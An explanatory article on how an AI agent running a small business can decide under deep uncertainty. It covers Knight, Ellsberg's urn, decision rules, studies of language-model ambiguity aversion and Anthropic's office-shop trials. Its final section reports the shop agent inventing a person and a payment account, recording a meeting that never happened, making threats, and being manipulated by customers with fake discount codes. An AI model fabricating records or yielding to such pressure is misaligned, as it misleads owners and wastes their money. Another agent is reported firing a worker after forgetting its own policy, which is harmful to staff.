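# How an autonomous agent running a small business should handle deep uncertainty

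## Deep uncertainty and the agent that runs a firm

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence model that uses tools, such as email, a bank card or an ordering system, to carry out many steps without a person directing each one. Since 2025, a few agents have run small businesses with real money. They choose stock, set prices, deal with suppliers and in some cases hire staff. The owner of such a business is the person or company that funds it, is legally responsible for it and has authority over the agent.

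Deep uncertainty, a term from policy research, describes situations in which people do not know, or cannot agree on, how likely different futures are, how actions lead to outcomes, or how to value those outcomes. Shopkeepers face it when a government starts discussing new import rules, or when they sign a lease without knowing whether the street will attract customers. An agent running a business makes the same kinds of decisions, but with someone else's money, often faster than the owner can follow, and with an unreliable memory of what it did last week.

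### What the agent consists of

An agent that runs a firm is built around a language model, a program that reads text and writes a continuation. The model cannot buy anything by itself, so other software runs it in a loop. The model reads the latest messages and writes a request to use a tool, the software carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the model reads again. In *Reality*, a Latent Space interview, the founders of the testing company Andon Labs describe a deliberately simple version with little more than a loop and a set of tools. They built it for Vending-Bench, a simulated vending machine business that they released in February 2025. They then asked Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, for a corner of its San Francisco office where they could try running a real one.

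In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the agent running the office shop was instructed to make a profit by stocking popular products and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It had a starting budget and could search the web, write to suppliers and to the people who restocked the fridge, chat with customers and change prices at the checkout. The instructions also addressed the model as "the owner of a vending machine", but it was only playing that role and could not be sued for debts such as unpaid rent.

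The agent's memory is an unusual component because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, its context window, and a shop that trades for weeks produces far more emails, orders and receipts than will fit. The first version of Vending-Bench used a sliding window, in which the oldest text dropped out as new text came in. The model loses whatever drops out unless it was recorded somewhere the model later looks. Anthropic gave its shop agent a notebook for this reason, to hold information such as current balances and projected cash flow. The agent then depends on its notes, which can be wrong. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, describes a trial at the magazine Fortune in which an overloaded agent lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when it had not bought them.

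The office shop began as a small fridge with an iPad on top, and it lost money. By December, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an account of the trial's second phase, reported newer models, better tools, extra sites in New York and London, and few loss-making weeks. By June 2026 Andon Labs also had agents running a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. The San Francisco agent told Sherwood News that it used separate services for payments, the sales kiosk and staff administration. Lukas Petersson, one of Andon Labs' two founders, told Lichtenberg that agents do best in the simplest operations, that the vending machine was still ahead, and that contractors, baristas and city regulators make the other businesses messier. Their behaviour is also the hardest for an agent to predict.

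### Risk, ambiguity and deep uncertainty

Most later work on uncertainty starts from a distinction that the economist Frank Knight drew in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). Knight proposed the word "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure, and kept "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. He borrowed an example of risk from the champagne trade. No producer can say which bottles will burst, but a nearly constant share bursts every year, so the producer books the loss as a cost and passes it on in the price. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge the factory faces the unmeasurable kind. The manufacturer will do calculations, but the situation is so unlike any other that there are no comparable cases to count.

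Breakage in a shop is risk in Knight's sense. Suppose a shop buys 1,000 glass jars a year at $4 each and knows from long experience that 2 percent arrive broken. It should expect to lose about 20 jars, or $80, and can recover the loss by adding roughly 8 cents to the price of each jar it sells. The agent can calculate this from the breakage records and needs no special rule.

Ambiguity is uncertainty in which the decision maker can list the outcomes but does not know their probabilities, or knows them only within a range. Demand for a new product is a common case. Suppose the agent can buy 40 bottles of an unfamiliar soft drink at $2 and sell them at $5. For simplicity, assume the drink either catches on and all 40 sell, for a profit of $120, or flops and 5 sell, for a loss of $55. If *p* is the chance that it catches on, the expected profit in dollars is 120*p* − 55(1 − *p*), or 175*p* −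 55, which is above zero only when *p* exceeds about 0.31. If the agent can only estimate that *p* is between 0.2 and 0.7, the expected profit is between −$20 and +$67.50, so the calculation does not settle whether to buy.

Knight discussed a simple version of this problem, an urn that holds red and black balls in unknown numbers, and thought that a person forced to bet would have to act as if the colours were equally likely. If the agent assumed even odds for the soft drink, it would expect a profit of $32.50 and decide to buy. But it would be assuming those odds because it knew nothing about the drink, and people disagree about whether anyone should spend money on that basis.

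Deep uncertainty exists when experts or the people affected do not know, or cannot agree on, at least one of three things: the right model of how the main forces in a system relate to each other, the probabilities to assign to the important variables, or how to weigh the possible outcomes against one another. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the research institute RAND, gives this definition, which is the one now in use. Researchers usually credit the idea to Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a RAND book on long-term policy.

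Suppose an agent runs a shop that imports most of its pottery from one foreign maker, and the government announces a review of the rules for small consignments. The agent has no sensible probability for a rule change. It also has no model of what a change would do, because the maker might absorb the new cost or stop exporting, and rival shops might suffer more or less than this one. Nor is it clear what the owner wants, since one owner would accept six months of losses to keep the staff on, while another would rather close early with some savings left. Knowing the exact odds of a rule change would not resolve the last two difficulties.

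Knight's "uncertainty" covers both ambiguity and much of deep uncertainty, and the categories are not sharply separated. Knight conceded that an insurable hazard and a unique judgment differ only in degree, since nothing is wholly without precedent. A problem can also change category over time. After fifty weeks of selling the soft drink, the agent will have decent figures for it, and the ambiguity will have shrunk to something near ordinary risk. Selling pottery for just as long will not show the agent what a ministry is going to decide.

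### Why a small firm is a hard setting

Methods for deep uncertainty were developed for governments planning over very long horizons, with climate policy as a standard example. A government can afford a precaution that helps in only a few possible futures, but a small firm often can't, mostly because it lacks the cash. The Stockholm café started in mid-April 2026 with a budget of about $21,000. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that it had spent over $16,000 of that by mid-May, against sales of $5,700. Some of the spending was for setup, so the pace may not have continued, but by then a single bad order of a few thousand dollars could have used up the rest of the budget.

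Small firms also learn slowly, because they see few customers. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reported in November that the café recorded fewer than ten purchases on most days. Suppose it had ten a day, and one in ten included a sandwich. After a month, the agent would have seen 300 purchases, about 30 of them with a sandwich. With a 95 percent confidence interval, the true rate could still be anywhere from 20 to 40 a month. The season would change before the agent had enough data to narrow that range.

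Knight thought sensible people treat most one-off gambles as one among the many they will face in a lifetime, much as the champagne producer can ignore the fate of any one bottle because there are thousands of others. He made an exception for decisions that stake a person's whole fortune. The agent in San Francisco received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of turning a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. For a firm of that size, a lease is close to Knight's exception. If it goes wrong, the result may be ruin, a loss that ends the firm and so can't be made up by later good luck.

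Other people also depend on the firm for their income. In its own trials, Andon Labs reduces that dependence by formally employing the shop staff itself and guaranteeing their pay, as Lichtenberg notes. It also describes the café as a controlled environment for finding failures, not a commercial venture, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. The trials are therefore good evidence of what agents decide but weaker evidence of how those decisions would affect people elsewhere, since a barista whose wages depended on the café's sales would have been worse off.

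### Ordinary error

Many of these firms' mistakes have nothing to do with deep uncertainty. The café's agent ordered 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used, though anyone could have counted the napkins in the storeroom. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs told the Associated Press, in a story carried by PBS, that the context window was the likely cause, because once an old order drops out of it, the agent "completely forgets what she has ordered in the past."

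Under a workable test, a failure is an ordinary error if the agent could have settled the question before acting by looking something up or asking someone, with little effort relative to the importance of the decision. This holds even if the agent was very uncertain at the time and the stakes were high. In *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, Stan (2026) describes how the San Francisco agent dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. The agent had forgotten the policy it wrote. Although a job was at stake, this was an ordinary error because the agent could have checked both the timesheets and the policy.

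Uncertainty about the world and gaps in the agent's own records need different remedies. In the second phase of the office shop, Anthropic found that one of the most useful changes was making the agent follow procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before quoting them to a customer. The agent could also now see what it had paid for each item in stock. Better records like these prevent duplicate orders, but they don't help with a pending change in the law. Extra stock is a reasonable precaution against a supplier who may stop delivering, but it wastes money if the problem is the agent's forgetfulness, which a stock list would fix for free.

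It can be hard to tell from outside whether an agent was responding to uncertainty or had lost track of something it could have known. An agent that orders three thousand gloves for a small café may have feared a shortage or forgotten its last order, and only its notes and messages would show which. Many episodes involve both problems. On some days the café's agent ordered far too much bread, and on others it missed the bakeries' daily deadline, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. The agent could have known the deadline, but not how many people would want a sandwich that day.

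### Hedge, escalate, or keep the choice open

When the agent has checked everything it can and is still uncertain, it has three main responses, which the pottery shop can illustrate. The shop has $1,500 in the bank and must order its autumn stock from either the foreign maker or a more expensive domestic one. The agent writes down two scenarios, which are descriptions of possible futures with no probabilities attached, and works out the profit or loss from each order in each scenario.

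| Order | Import rules stay the same | Import rules tighten |
|---|---|---|
| All from abroad | +$3,000 | −$2,000 |
| All from the domestic maker | −$500 | +$2,500 |
| Half from each | +$1,250 | +$250 |

If the rules stay the same, rivals with cheap imports undercut the domestic pottery. If they tighten, the foreign consignment gets stuck at the border and the domestic pottery sells well. A shop with $1,500 cannot survive a loss of $2,000, so ordering everything from abroad risks ruin. Splitting the order is a hedge, a mix of actions that does tolerably in several scenarios but usually gives up something in the most likely one. Here it gives up $1,750 of profit if the rules stay the same. *Despite Deep Scientific Uncertainty, Long-Term Problems Can Be Tackled* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2006) describes the same idea on a larger scale, with computer programs that help planners frame strategies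 that work well across a wide range of plausible futures. The weakness of a hedge is that it depends on which scenarios the agent considers. This agent did not consider one in which customers lose interest in pottery altogether, where the split order might also lose money.

The agent can also escalate, by passing the decision to the owner or asking for approval before it acts. The owner of the pottery shop probably has no better idea of what the government will do, but can say whether keeping the staff matters more than keeping the savings. The owner may also have another $5,000 to put in, which would remove the risk of ruin. Knight included something similar among the standard ways of dealing with uncertainty, which was to leave it to the people best placed to bear it. Anthropic built a form of escalation into the second phase of its office shop by withholding access to a payment interface,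 so that the agent always had to check with a human before buying. Escalation delays decisions and takes up the owner's time, and if the owner has to approve every routine purchase, the owner is running the shop instead of the agent.

The remaining response is to avoid irreversible commitments, meaning actions that are impossible to undo or would cost the firm a lot to undo. The agent might order four weeks' stock from abroad at a slightly worse price instead of signing a contract for the year, and reconsider when the review ends. The value of keeping a choice open until more is known is called option value. It depends on whether more information is actually coming, because if it never comes, the firm pays extra every month and gains nothing from waiting.

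Inaction is still risky, since a shop must pay rent even when it does nothing. Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2005) warn in *Shaping the Future* that people facing uncertainty often do nothing or take steps that make the long-term outlook worse. Andon Labs' founders told Latent Space that in an early run of Vending-Bench, a Claude model announced it was closing the business to save its remaining money. The simulation had no way to close the business, so the $2 daily fee kept draining the account, and the model reported the charge to the FBI as cybercrime. In the office shop, a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, and the agent replied that it would keep the request in mind. An agent that keeps deliberating in search of a safer answer also spends the owner's money. According to Tuutti, the bill for running the café's model matched or exceeded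 what the café took in on many days.

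## Ellsberg's urn: rules for choosing when the odds are unknown

The agent had only a range of odds for the soft drink, so it could not calculate a single expected profit. Knight's answer was to assume even odds, but in 1961 Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* described bets on which many people did not do this. Decision theorists still disagree about whether those people were making a mistake, and they have proposed several rules for choosing without firm odds. Two shops facing the same decision can place different orders because they follow different rules.

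### The three-colour urn

An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball at random, and four bets are on offer.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

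Ellsberg asked people to choose between a bet on red and a bet on black, and then between a bet on red-or-yellow and a bet on black-or-yellow. Very often they chose red first and black-or-yellow second. Both bets have known odds, 30 in 90 and 60 in 90.

No set of probabilities fits this pair of choices. If a person assigns chances *r*, *b* and *y* to red, black and yellow, the four bets have winning chances of *r*, *b*, *r* + *y* and *b* + *y*. Someone who prefers red to black must think that *r* is greater than *b*. Someone who prefers black-or-yellow to red-or-yellow must think that *b* + *y* is greater than *r* + *y*, so *b* is greater than *r*, which contradicts the first preference. Risk aversion doesn't remove the contradiction in a single draw, because every bet pays either $100 or nothing, and anyone who prefers $100 to nothing will want the likelier win.

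In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage showed that anyone whose choices obey a short list of axioms acts as if maximising expected utility under one set of probabilities. (Utility measures how much an outcome is worth to the person choosing.) The common choices in Ellsberg's urn break one of those axioms, the sure-thing principle, which holds that if two actions have the same result in some event, that result should not affect the choice between them. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) states the principle formally. If *f*ₐ*h* is the action that follows *f* when event A happens and *h* when it does not, then a person should prefer *f*ₐ*h* to *g*ₐ*h* exactly when they prefer *f*ₐ*h*′ to *g*ₐ*h*′. In the urn, A is "the ball is red or black". A yellow ball pays $0 under both bets in the first choice and $100 under both in the second, and that change alone reverses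 many people's ranking.

Ellsberg's evidence was informal, drawn from questions he had put to colleagues and acquaintances. He reported that Savage himself broke the axiom when last tested, while the economists Gérard Debreu and Paul Samuelson kept to it. He also described a version with two urns, one holding 50 red and 50 black balls and the other 100 balls in an unknown mix. Most people preferred the known urn whichever colour won. Many still preferred it when it held only 49 winning balls, so they would give up a little to know the odds.

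This preference for known over unknown odds is called ambiguity aversion. *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013) calls it ubiquitous in the real world. Experiments have mostly confirmed it for gains, but in some studies of losses people preferred the unknown odds. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) tested the full set of axioms behind expected utility in the laboratory. People's choices fitted the axioms as well when the odds were unknown as when they were known, and the subjects differed a great deal from one another. Ambiguity aversion is therefore common, but assuming that any particular owner has it would be a poor guess.

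### One stocking decision under several rules

Suppose an agent buys a product at $6 a unit and sells it at $10, and unsold units are worthless. It can order 20, 60 or 100 units, and demand will be 20, 60 or 100 units. An order of 60 costs $360, so if demand is only 20, the agent takes in $200 and loses $160. The other profits are calculated the same way.

| Order | Demand 20 | Demand 60 | Demand 100 |
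|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units | +$80 | +$80 | +$80 |
| 60 units | −$160 | +$240 | +$240 |
| 100 units | −$400 | $0 | +$400 |

This is ambiguity rather than deep uncertainty, because the agent knows every possible outcome. The calculations below treat each dollar as equally valuable, which is reasonable only if no loss in the table would ruin the shop.

**Equal odds.** With *n* scenarios, the agent gives each a probability of 1/*n* and picks the order with the highest average profit. The averages are $80, $106.67 and $0, so it orders 60 units. This choice depends on how the agent lists the scenarios. If it splits weak demand into "bad weather" and "a rival opens", two of its four scenarios now have 20 customers. The average for 60 units falls to $40, so the agent orders 20 instead, even though it has learned nothing new about the market.

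Under **maxmin**, a rule from the statistician Abraham Wald, the agent finds the worst profit for each order and picks the order whose worst profit is highest. The worst profits are $80, −$160 and −$400, so it orders 20. It would do the same if strong demand brought in $40,000, because only the worst profit for each order counts. If the agent added the option of ordering nothing and a scenario with no customers, it would order nothing.

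**Hurwicz's weighting.** The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed scoring each action as *h* × (best profit) + (1 − *h*) × (worst profit), where *h* runs from 0 for a complete pessimist to 1 for a complete optimist. The scores here are 80 for the small order, 400*h* − 160 for the medium one and 800*h* − 400 for the large one. All three equal 80 when *h* is 0.6. Below that the agent orders 20, and above it the agent orders 100. It never strictly prefers 60, because the formula leaves out middling demand, where the medium order does best.

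**Minimax regret.** Savage discussed a rule based on regret, which is the best profit available in a scenario minus the profit an action earns there. The agent picks the action whose largest regret is smallest. The best profits in the three columns are $80, $240 and $400, so the largest regrets are $320 for 20 units, $240 for 60 and $480 for 100. The agent orders 60. If the supplier withdraws the 100-unit pack, the best profit at high demand falls to $240, the largest regret from ordering 20 falls to $160, and the agent orders 20. A supplier who knew the agent used this rule could therefore get it to order 60 units instead of 20 by listing a 100-unit pack, even though the agent wouldn't buy that pack.

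Maxmin, Hurwicz's weighting and minimax regret require no probabilities, so an agent can use them under deep uncertainty if it can list scenarios and profits. But Ellsberg showed that none of them explains the urn choices. All four bets have the same best and worst results, and the regrets in the first choice are identical to those in the second. The people choosing knew that a third of the balls were red, but these rules cannot use that partial knowledge.

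**Maxmin expected utility.** Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler supplied that place in 1989. The agent keeps a set *C* of probability distributions that it considers reasonable, works out each action's expected utility under every one of them, and scores the action by the lowest result:

V(*a*) = min over *p* in *C* of Σ *p*(*s*) *u*(*a*, *s*),

where *s* runs over the scenarios and *u*(*a*, *s*) is the utility of action *a* in scenario *s*. In the urn, *C* contains every mix from no black balls to 60. The lowest expected winnings are $33.33 for red, $0 for black, $33.33 for red-or-yellow and $66.67 for black-or-yellow, which matches the common choices.

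For the stocking decision, suppose the agent puts the chance *q* of weak demand between 0.2 and 0.5 and splits the remaining probability equally between demand of 60 and 100. The expected profits are $80 for the small order, 240 − 400*q* for the medium one and 200 − 600*q* for the large one. At *q* = 0.5, the worst case for both larger orders, the profits are $80, $40 and −$100, so the agent orders 20. The medium order beats $80 whenever *q* is below 0.4. If the agent could lower its upper limit to 0.38, it would order 60, so an hour spent checking where the 0.5 came from might be more useful than debating rules.

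Ellsberg had already suggested a less cautious version, in which the chooser also has a best guess at the odds and a degree of confidence *c* in it. The score is *c* × (expected value under the best guess) + (1 − *c*) × (lowest reasonable expected value). If the best guess is equal odds, the medium order scores 106.67*c* + 40(1 − *c*), which exceeds 80 when *c* is above 0.6. In Ellsberg's own example, where a win is worth 6 and *c* is one quarter, the urn bets score 2, 0.5, 2.5 and 4. When a small sample of balls raises *c* to three quarters, the scores become 2, 1.5, 3.5 and 4. The bets with known odds still score higher, but by less. An agent's preference for known odds should weaken in the same way as it gathers sales data.

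**The smooth model.** In 2005 Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji replaced the single worst case with a weighted average over all the reasonable distributions:

V(*a*) = Σ *μ*(*p*) *φ*(expected utility of *a* under *p*).

Here *μ*(*p*) is the weight that the agent gives to distribution *p*, and *φ* is a curve that bends downwards if the agent dislikes ambiguity, so that a shortfall counts for more than an equal surplus. Suppose the agent thinks *q* is either 0.2 or 0.5 and gives each half the weight. The medium order then has an expected profit of $160 or $40. If *φ* is a straight line, the medium order is worth $100, and the agent prefers it to the certain $80 from the small order. If *φ* is a square root, the medium order is worth as much as a certain $90, and the agent still orders 60. If *φ* is the sharper curve −1/*x*, the medium order is worth only $64, and the agent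 orders 20. The large order earns no more than the small one at either value of *q*, so the agent would not prefer it however cautious or bold *φ* made the agent.

Other rules suit narrower problems. For example, Herbert Scarf's formula sets order sizes when only the average and spread of demand are known. Under Truman Bewley's rule, the agent keeps to the status quo unless an alternative is better under every reasonable distribution.

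### Is it a mistake to prefer known odds?

Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue in *The ambiguity aversion literature* that anyone who accepts the common urn choices as rational must also accept behaviour that most economists would consider absurd, such as sensitivity to irrelevant sunk costs and aversion to information. The three-colour urn can produce both.

Suppose an agent follows maxmin expected utility and holds the black-or-yellow bet, which has a lowest expected value of $66.67. Before the result is announced, someone offers to tell the agent for free whether the ball is yellow, and then let it swap its bet for red-or-yellow. If the ball is yellow, both bets pay, so swapping makes no difference. If it isn't, the agent is choosing between red and black. The remaining balls are 30 red and somewhere from 0 to 60 black, so the chance of red is at least a third, while the chance of black could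 be zero. The agent therefore swaps to red. Its overall plan now pays on red or yellow, which is the bet it rejected at the start, with a lowest expected value of $33.33. An agent that foresaw this would pay up to $33 to avoid the free information.

Economists call such a reversal dynamic inconsistency. The plan that looked best at the start no longer looks best when it is time to carry it out, even though nothing unforeseen has happened. The agent could avoid this by refusing to swap, but then it would bet on black after hearing "not yellow", while an agent that had started with the plain choice between red and black would bet on red after the same news. The two would differ only because of what a yellow ball would have paid, which is close to letting a sunk cost decide, since both know that the ball is not yellow.

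Ellsberg anticipated part of the criticism and answered it by imagining a cautious chooser, who follows the best guess when betting pennies but wants to know more when the stakes are important. This person does not choose erratically, and never takes an action when another available one would do better in every case. Ellsberg saw no obvious reason to think such people would do worse in the long run. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* credits him with the stronger claim that even a fully rational person ought not to maximise expected utility in these situations, but his 1961 paper does not go that far. In it, he declined to judge whether the people who broke the axioms were foolish, and added that he was one of them.

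Only partial information can make the cautious agent worse off by its own standards, because complete information lets it pick the best action in every scenario. In the stocking example, a free and perfect demand forecast would raise the lowest expected profit from $80 to $200. When partial information could do harm, the agent can commit to a plan in advance and have ordinary software carry it out. An agent whose plan has dropped out of its context window is more vulnerable to this harm, since it will make a new decision based on whatever it has just read.

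The critics also lack a full alternative. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *Rejoinder*, concede that the Bayesian approach, which requires a single set of probabilities, does not explain what makes beliefs reasonable or how people should form them. In the stocking example, a Bayesian agent orders 60 if it settles on a 35 percent chance of weak demand and 20 if it settles on 45 percent. If its evidence can't distinguish the two, requiring it to pick one produces a definite order without giving it better grounds for that order.

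Caution can be defended without breaking any axiom. Whelan (2025), in *Ambiguity and the Variance of Gambles*, challenges the usual dismissal of risk aversion as an explanation for Ellsberg's findings. Repeated bets show why risk aversion can matter. Suppose a ball is drawn from the three-colour urn 30 times and put back each time, and the 60 unknown balls are equally likely to be all black or all yellow. A bet on red wins about 10 times, and rarely fewer than 5. A bet on black also wins 10 times on average, but has a 50% chance of never winning. Someone with a single set of probabilities and an ordinary dislike of risk would choose red. A shop that commits to the same new product for 30 weeks is in much the same position.

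Caution is harder to defend when the agent applies it to one small choice at a time. Suppose bets on black and yellow cost $20 each. Either bet could be worthless, so an agent following maxmin expected utility turns down each on its own. Together they cost $40 and win $100 with a probability of two thirds whatever the mix, for an expected gain of $26.67. Similarly, an agent that can't tell whether customers will want umbrellas or sun hats may do well to stock some of both, but it will see this only if it evaluates the orders together.

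Small orders also slow down learning. An agent that orders 20 units sells 20 at every level of demand in the table, so unless it counts the customers it turned away, it can't learn from its sales records that 60 people wanted the product. It then has the same reason to place a small order next month. Ellsberg noticed a related bias in his own rule, which tends to favour familiar strategies, even quite risky ones, over new ones with unclear odds. He added that confidence in the familiar strategy may be self-deception.

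### Whose caution should count

The owner pays for a failed order, so the owner's attitude to ambiguity should normally determine whether the agent orders 20 units or 60. The agent should supply the estimates, such as a 0.2 to 0.5 chance of weak demand, because it may know more about the evidence than the owner does. How much expected profit to give up for protection against the uncertainty in that range depends on what the owner wants.

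In maxmin expected utility, a wide set *C* can reflect either poor evidence or a cautious temperament, and the two are hard to separate. Suppose the evidence supports an upper limit of 0.38, but the agent widens it to 0.5 to be safe. An owner who then applies the worst-case rule to the agent's range will order 20 units, instead of the 60 they would have ordered with the limit of 0.38. The smooth model is better for delegating the decision, even if nobody calculates it exactly, because the agent can fill in *μ* and the owner can choose *φ*.

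Owners differ in how large a loss they can absorb, and an agent that guesses their attitude may get it wrong. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) compared survey respondents with simulations of them by ChatGPT 4o and ChatGPT o1-mini. Both models generally portrayed the respondents as more risk-averse than they were, and the simulated attitudes differed between English and Chinese. The survey concerned risk, not ambiguity, but an agent that has to infer its owner's attitude from a short description could make a similar error. It could instead ask whether the owner would prefer a certain $80 or an order that earns between $40 and $160 on average, depending on facts nobody has yet, then use the answer to decide on this order and as a guide for similar ones.

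If nobody specifies an attitude, the agent will act on the one its model acquired in training. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) compared how six models and 100 people steered a drone in uncertain wind, judged how urgently patients needed care, and invested on noisy market signals. The paper warns that developers may deploy agents whose dispositions differ from people's in ways that current safety checks cannot detect, and that the consequences would be most severe where decisions are irreversible. The owner's attitude is also an imperfect guide, because the owner of a limited company can usually lose only the money invested and may welcome a gamble whose losses would fall partly on unpaid suppliers and staff.

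### What language models choose

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave language models the two-urn problem, asking about both colours. They ran it 100 times on each of four large models, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B. Every answer showed the ambiguity-averse pattern. Of the study's six questions about preferences, this was the only one on which all four models gave the typical human answer every time. On a question about loss aversion, for example, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B always gave the answer that fits expected utility.

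*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested smaller open models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo3 families. A typical question offered a choice between two urns, with the same prize for drawing a red ball from either. One urn held 25 red and 25 black balls, and the other held 50 in an unspecified mix. The researchers varied the prize and shuffled the order of the options. Most of the models chose the urn with the known mix nearly every time, far more often than people typically do. One version of Olmo3 mostly followed the order in which the options appeared, which made it seem indifferent to ambiguity.

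These results look like strong ambiguity aversion, but they could also come from a milder habit of breaking ties in favour of the safer-looking option. The two urns offer equal expected winnings to anyone who treats the colours alike, so choosing the known one does not reduce them. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) examined choices between a sure amount and a gamble with stated odds. Five of the models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, took the gamble on at least 94 percent of trials where it had the higher expected value. When the two were worth the same, most models chose the gamble on only 11 to 38 percent of trials. A model that breaks ties this way could choose the known urn every time and still switch as soon as that urn lost a winning ball. Tak and colleagues' sample question is also only about red, so someone who suspected that the unknown urn held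 fewer red balls would choose the known urn without breaking any axiom.

Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, measured how closely GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed expected utility, on a scale where zero means random choice. The models handled insurance claims and urn gambles while the experiment varied their temperature, a setting that controls how random their output is. *Temperature and SEU Sensitivity*, which covers GPT-4o and the urns, used 30 gambles with prizes of $0 to $3, and the urns ranged from known ball counts to unknown mixes. Temperature affected how closely GPT-4o followed expected utility in both kinds of task, but the experiment found no such relationship for Claude on the insurance claims. Helzner states that the method cannot test for ambiguity aversion, because its statistical model assumes expected utility. Given the temperature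 results, an agent's orders might also vary from week to week because its software settings make its choices noisy.

Newer models may not share the older ones' habits. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compared 20 models on risky choices. It found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, came close to maximising expected payoff and were not swayed by the order or framing of the options, while conversational models were swayed by both. But Tak and colleagues found near-complete ambiguity aversion even in reasoning models that handled known odds well, so skill with known odds does not guarantee neutrality towards unknown ones. None of these urn experiments covered the leading models of late 2026.

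When Bini and colleagues told models to think of themselves as rational investors who use expected utility, the share of answers consistent with that theory rose by only about 4 percentage points across the preference questions. On questions about known risks, adding a summary of common human errors and a warning to avoid them reduced that share by about 29 points. An owner who writes "be rational about uncertainty" in an agent's instructions should not expect it to help much.

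An agent running a shop also reads much that is irrelevant to its decisions. Zheng (2026), in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, showed models irrelevant images before they chose between a safe and a risky asset. Pleasant images raised the share of risky choices by 16.8 percentage points, though the models' stated probabilities hardly changed. By contrast, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that models deciding whether to accept contracts acted roughly rationally given their own stated chances of success. Together, these results suggest that an owner should check the agent's orders against its estimates, since the orders may not follow from the estimates even when the estimates are sound.

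The urn questions differ greatly from running a shop. They list the possible outcomes and end after one step, and Ellsberg's puzzle may appear many times in a model's training text. A shop agent has to work out for itself that demand is uncertain, and its order may depend more on a faulty stock record than on any attitude to ambiguity. A more realistic test would hide the stocking problem among ordinary emails and sales figures, and make caution lower expected profit. At equal odds, an agent that orders 20 units instead of 60 gives up about $27 of expected profit. Varying that amount would show how much expected profit the agent will give up to avoid unknown odds.

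## Anthropic's office shop: offers the agent could not check

The customers of Anthropic's office shop watched how the agent answered their messages and adjusted the next ones, whereas the unknown mix of balls in Ellsberg's urn stays the same whatever anyone bets. The agent's hardest decisions were about whom to believe, because it often could not tell whether a customer really had a discount or whether a message came from the person whose name was on it.

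### The first phase

The agent, which staff called Claudius, ran on the model Claude Sonnet 3.7. The business magazine Inc. dates this phase from March 13 to April 17, 2025. Customers were Anthropic employees, who wrote to the agent on the chat service Slack. The agent could pay Andon Labs staff by the hour to restock the fridge. Its email tool could not reach the outside world, and Andon Labs played the wholesalers, which the agent treated as real.

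One employee half-jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, and many others then wanted one. The agent quoted prices without researching them, bought a large number of cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. Anthropic attributes the steepest fall in the shop's value to this purchase. *What Is Claude?*, a New Yorker article by Lewis-Kraus, reports that tungsten sales cut the shop's net worth by 17 percent in one day.

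The agent also gave discount codes to people who asked for them, and let others use the codes to lower prices it had already quoted. According to Lewis-Kraus, employees made up their own codes, including one for 100 percent off. In CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test*, the head of Anthropic's testing team says that a colleague got $200 from the agent by claiming it had promised a discount earlier. Anthropic employees also had a standing 25 percent discount. When an employee pointed out that employees made up 99 percent of the customers, the agent agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

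The agent also made mistakes that did not involve dishonest customers. For a time, it told people to pay into a Venmo account it had invented. It kept selling Coke Zero for $3 after a customer pointed out that the same drink was free in the neighboring fridge. It also failed to take up the $100 offer for a $15 six-pack, which would have made $85 in profit.

On March 31 the agent described a conversation about restocking with "Sarah" from Andon Labs, but there was no such person. When a real employee pointed this out, the agent threatened to find another restocking service, and later claimed to have signed a contract in person at the Simpsons' cartoon address. The next morning it promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes, and it sent a string of emails to Anthropic's security staff. It then recorded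 in its notes a meeting that never took place, in which security explained everything as an April Fool's joke. After that it returned to normal. Anthropic does not know what caused the episode, but concedes that the experiment was somewhat deceptive. For example, the experimenters had told the agent that it was using email when it was on Slack. The agent could not settle a dispute by consulting its notes, because they were no more reliable than the messages.

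### The second phase

For the second phase, Anthropic switched to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and rewrote the instructions. The agent gained a database of customers and orders, a web browser, reminders, and payment links to collect money before ordering anything. Anthropic did not train a model for shopkeeping or add filters against manipulation. A separate agent took over custom clothing and other merchandise, much of which sold at a profit. Even some tungsten cubes made money, partly because Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine to engrave them itself.

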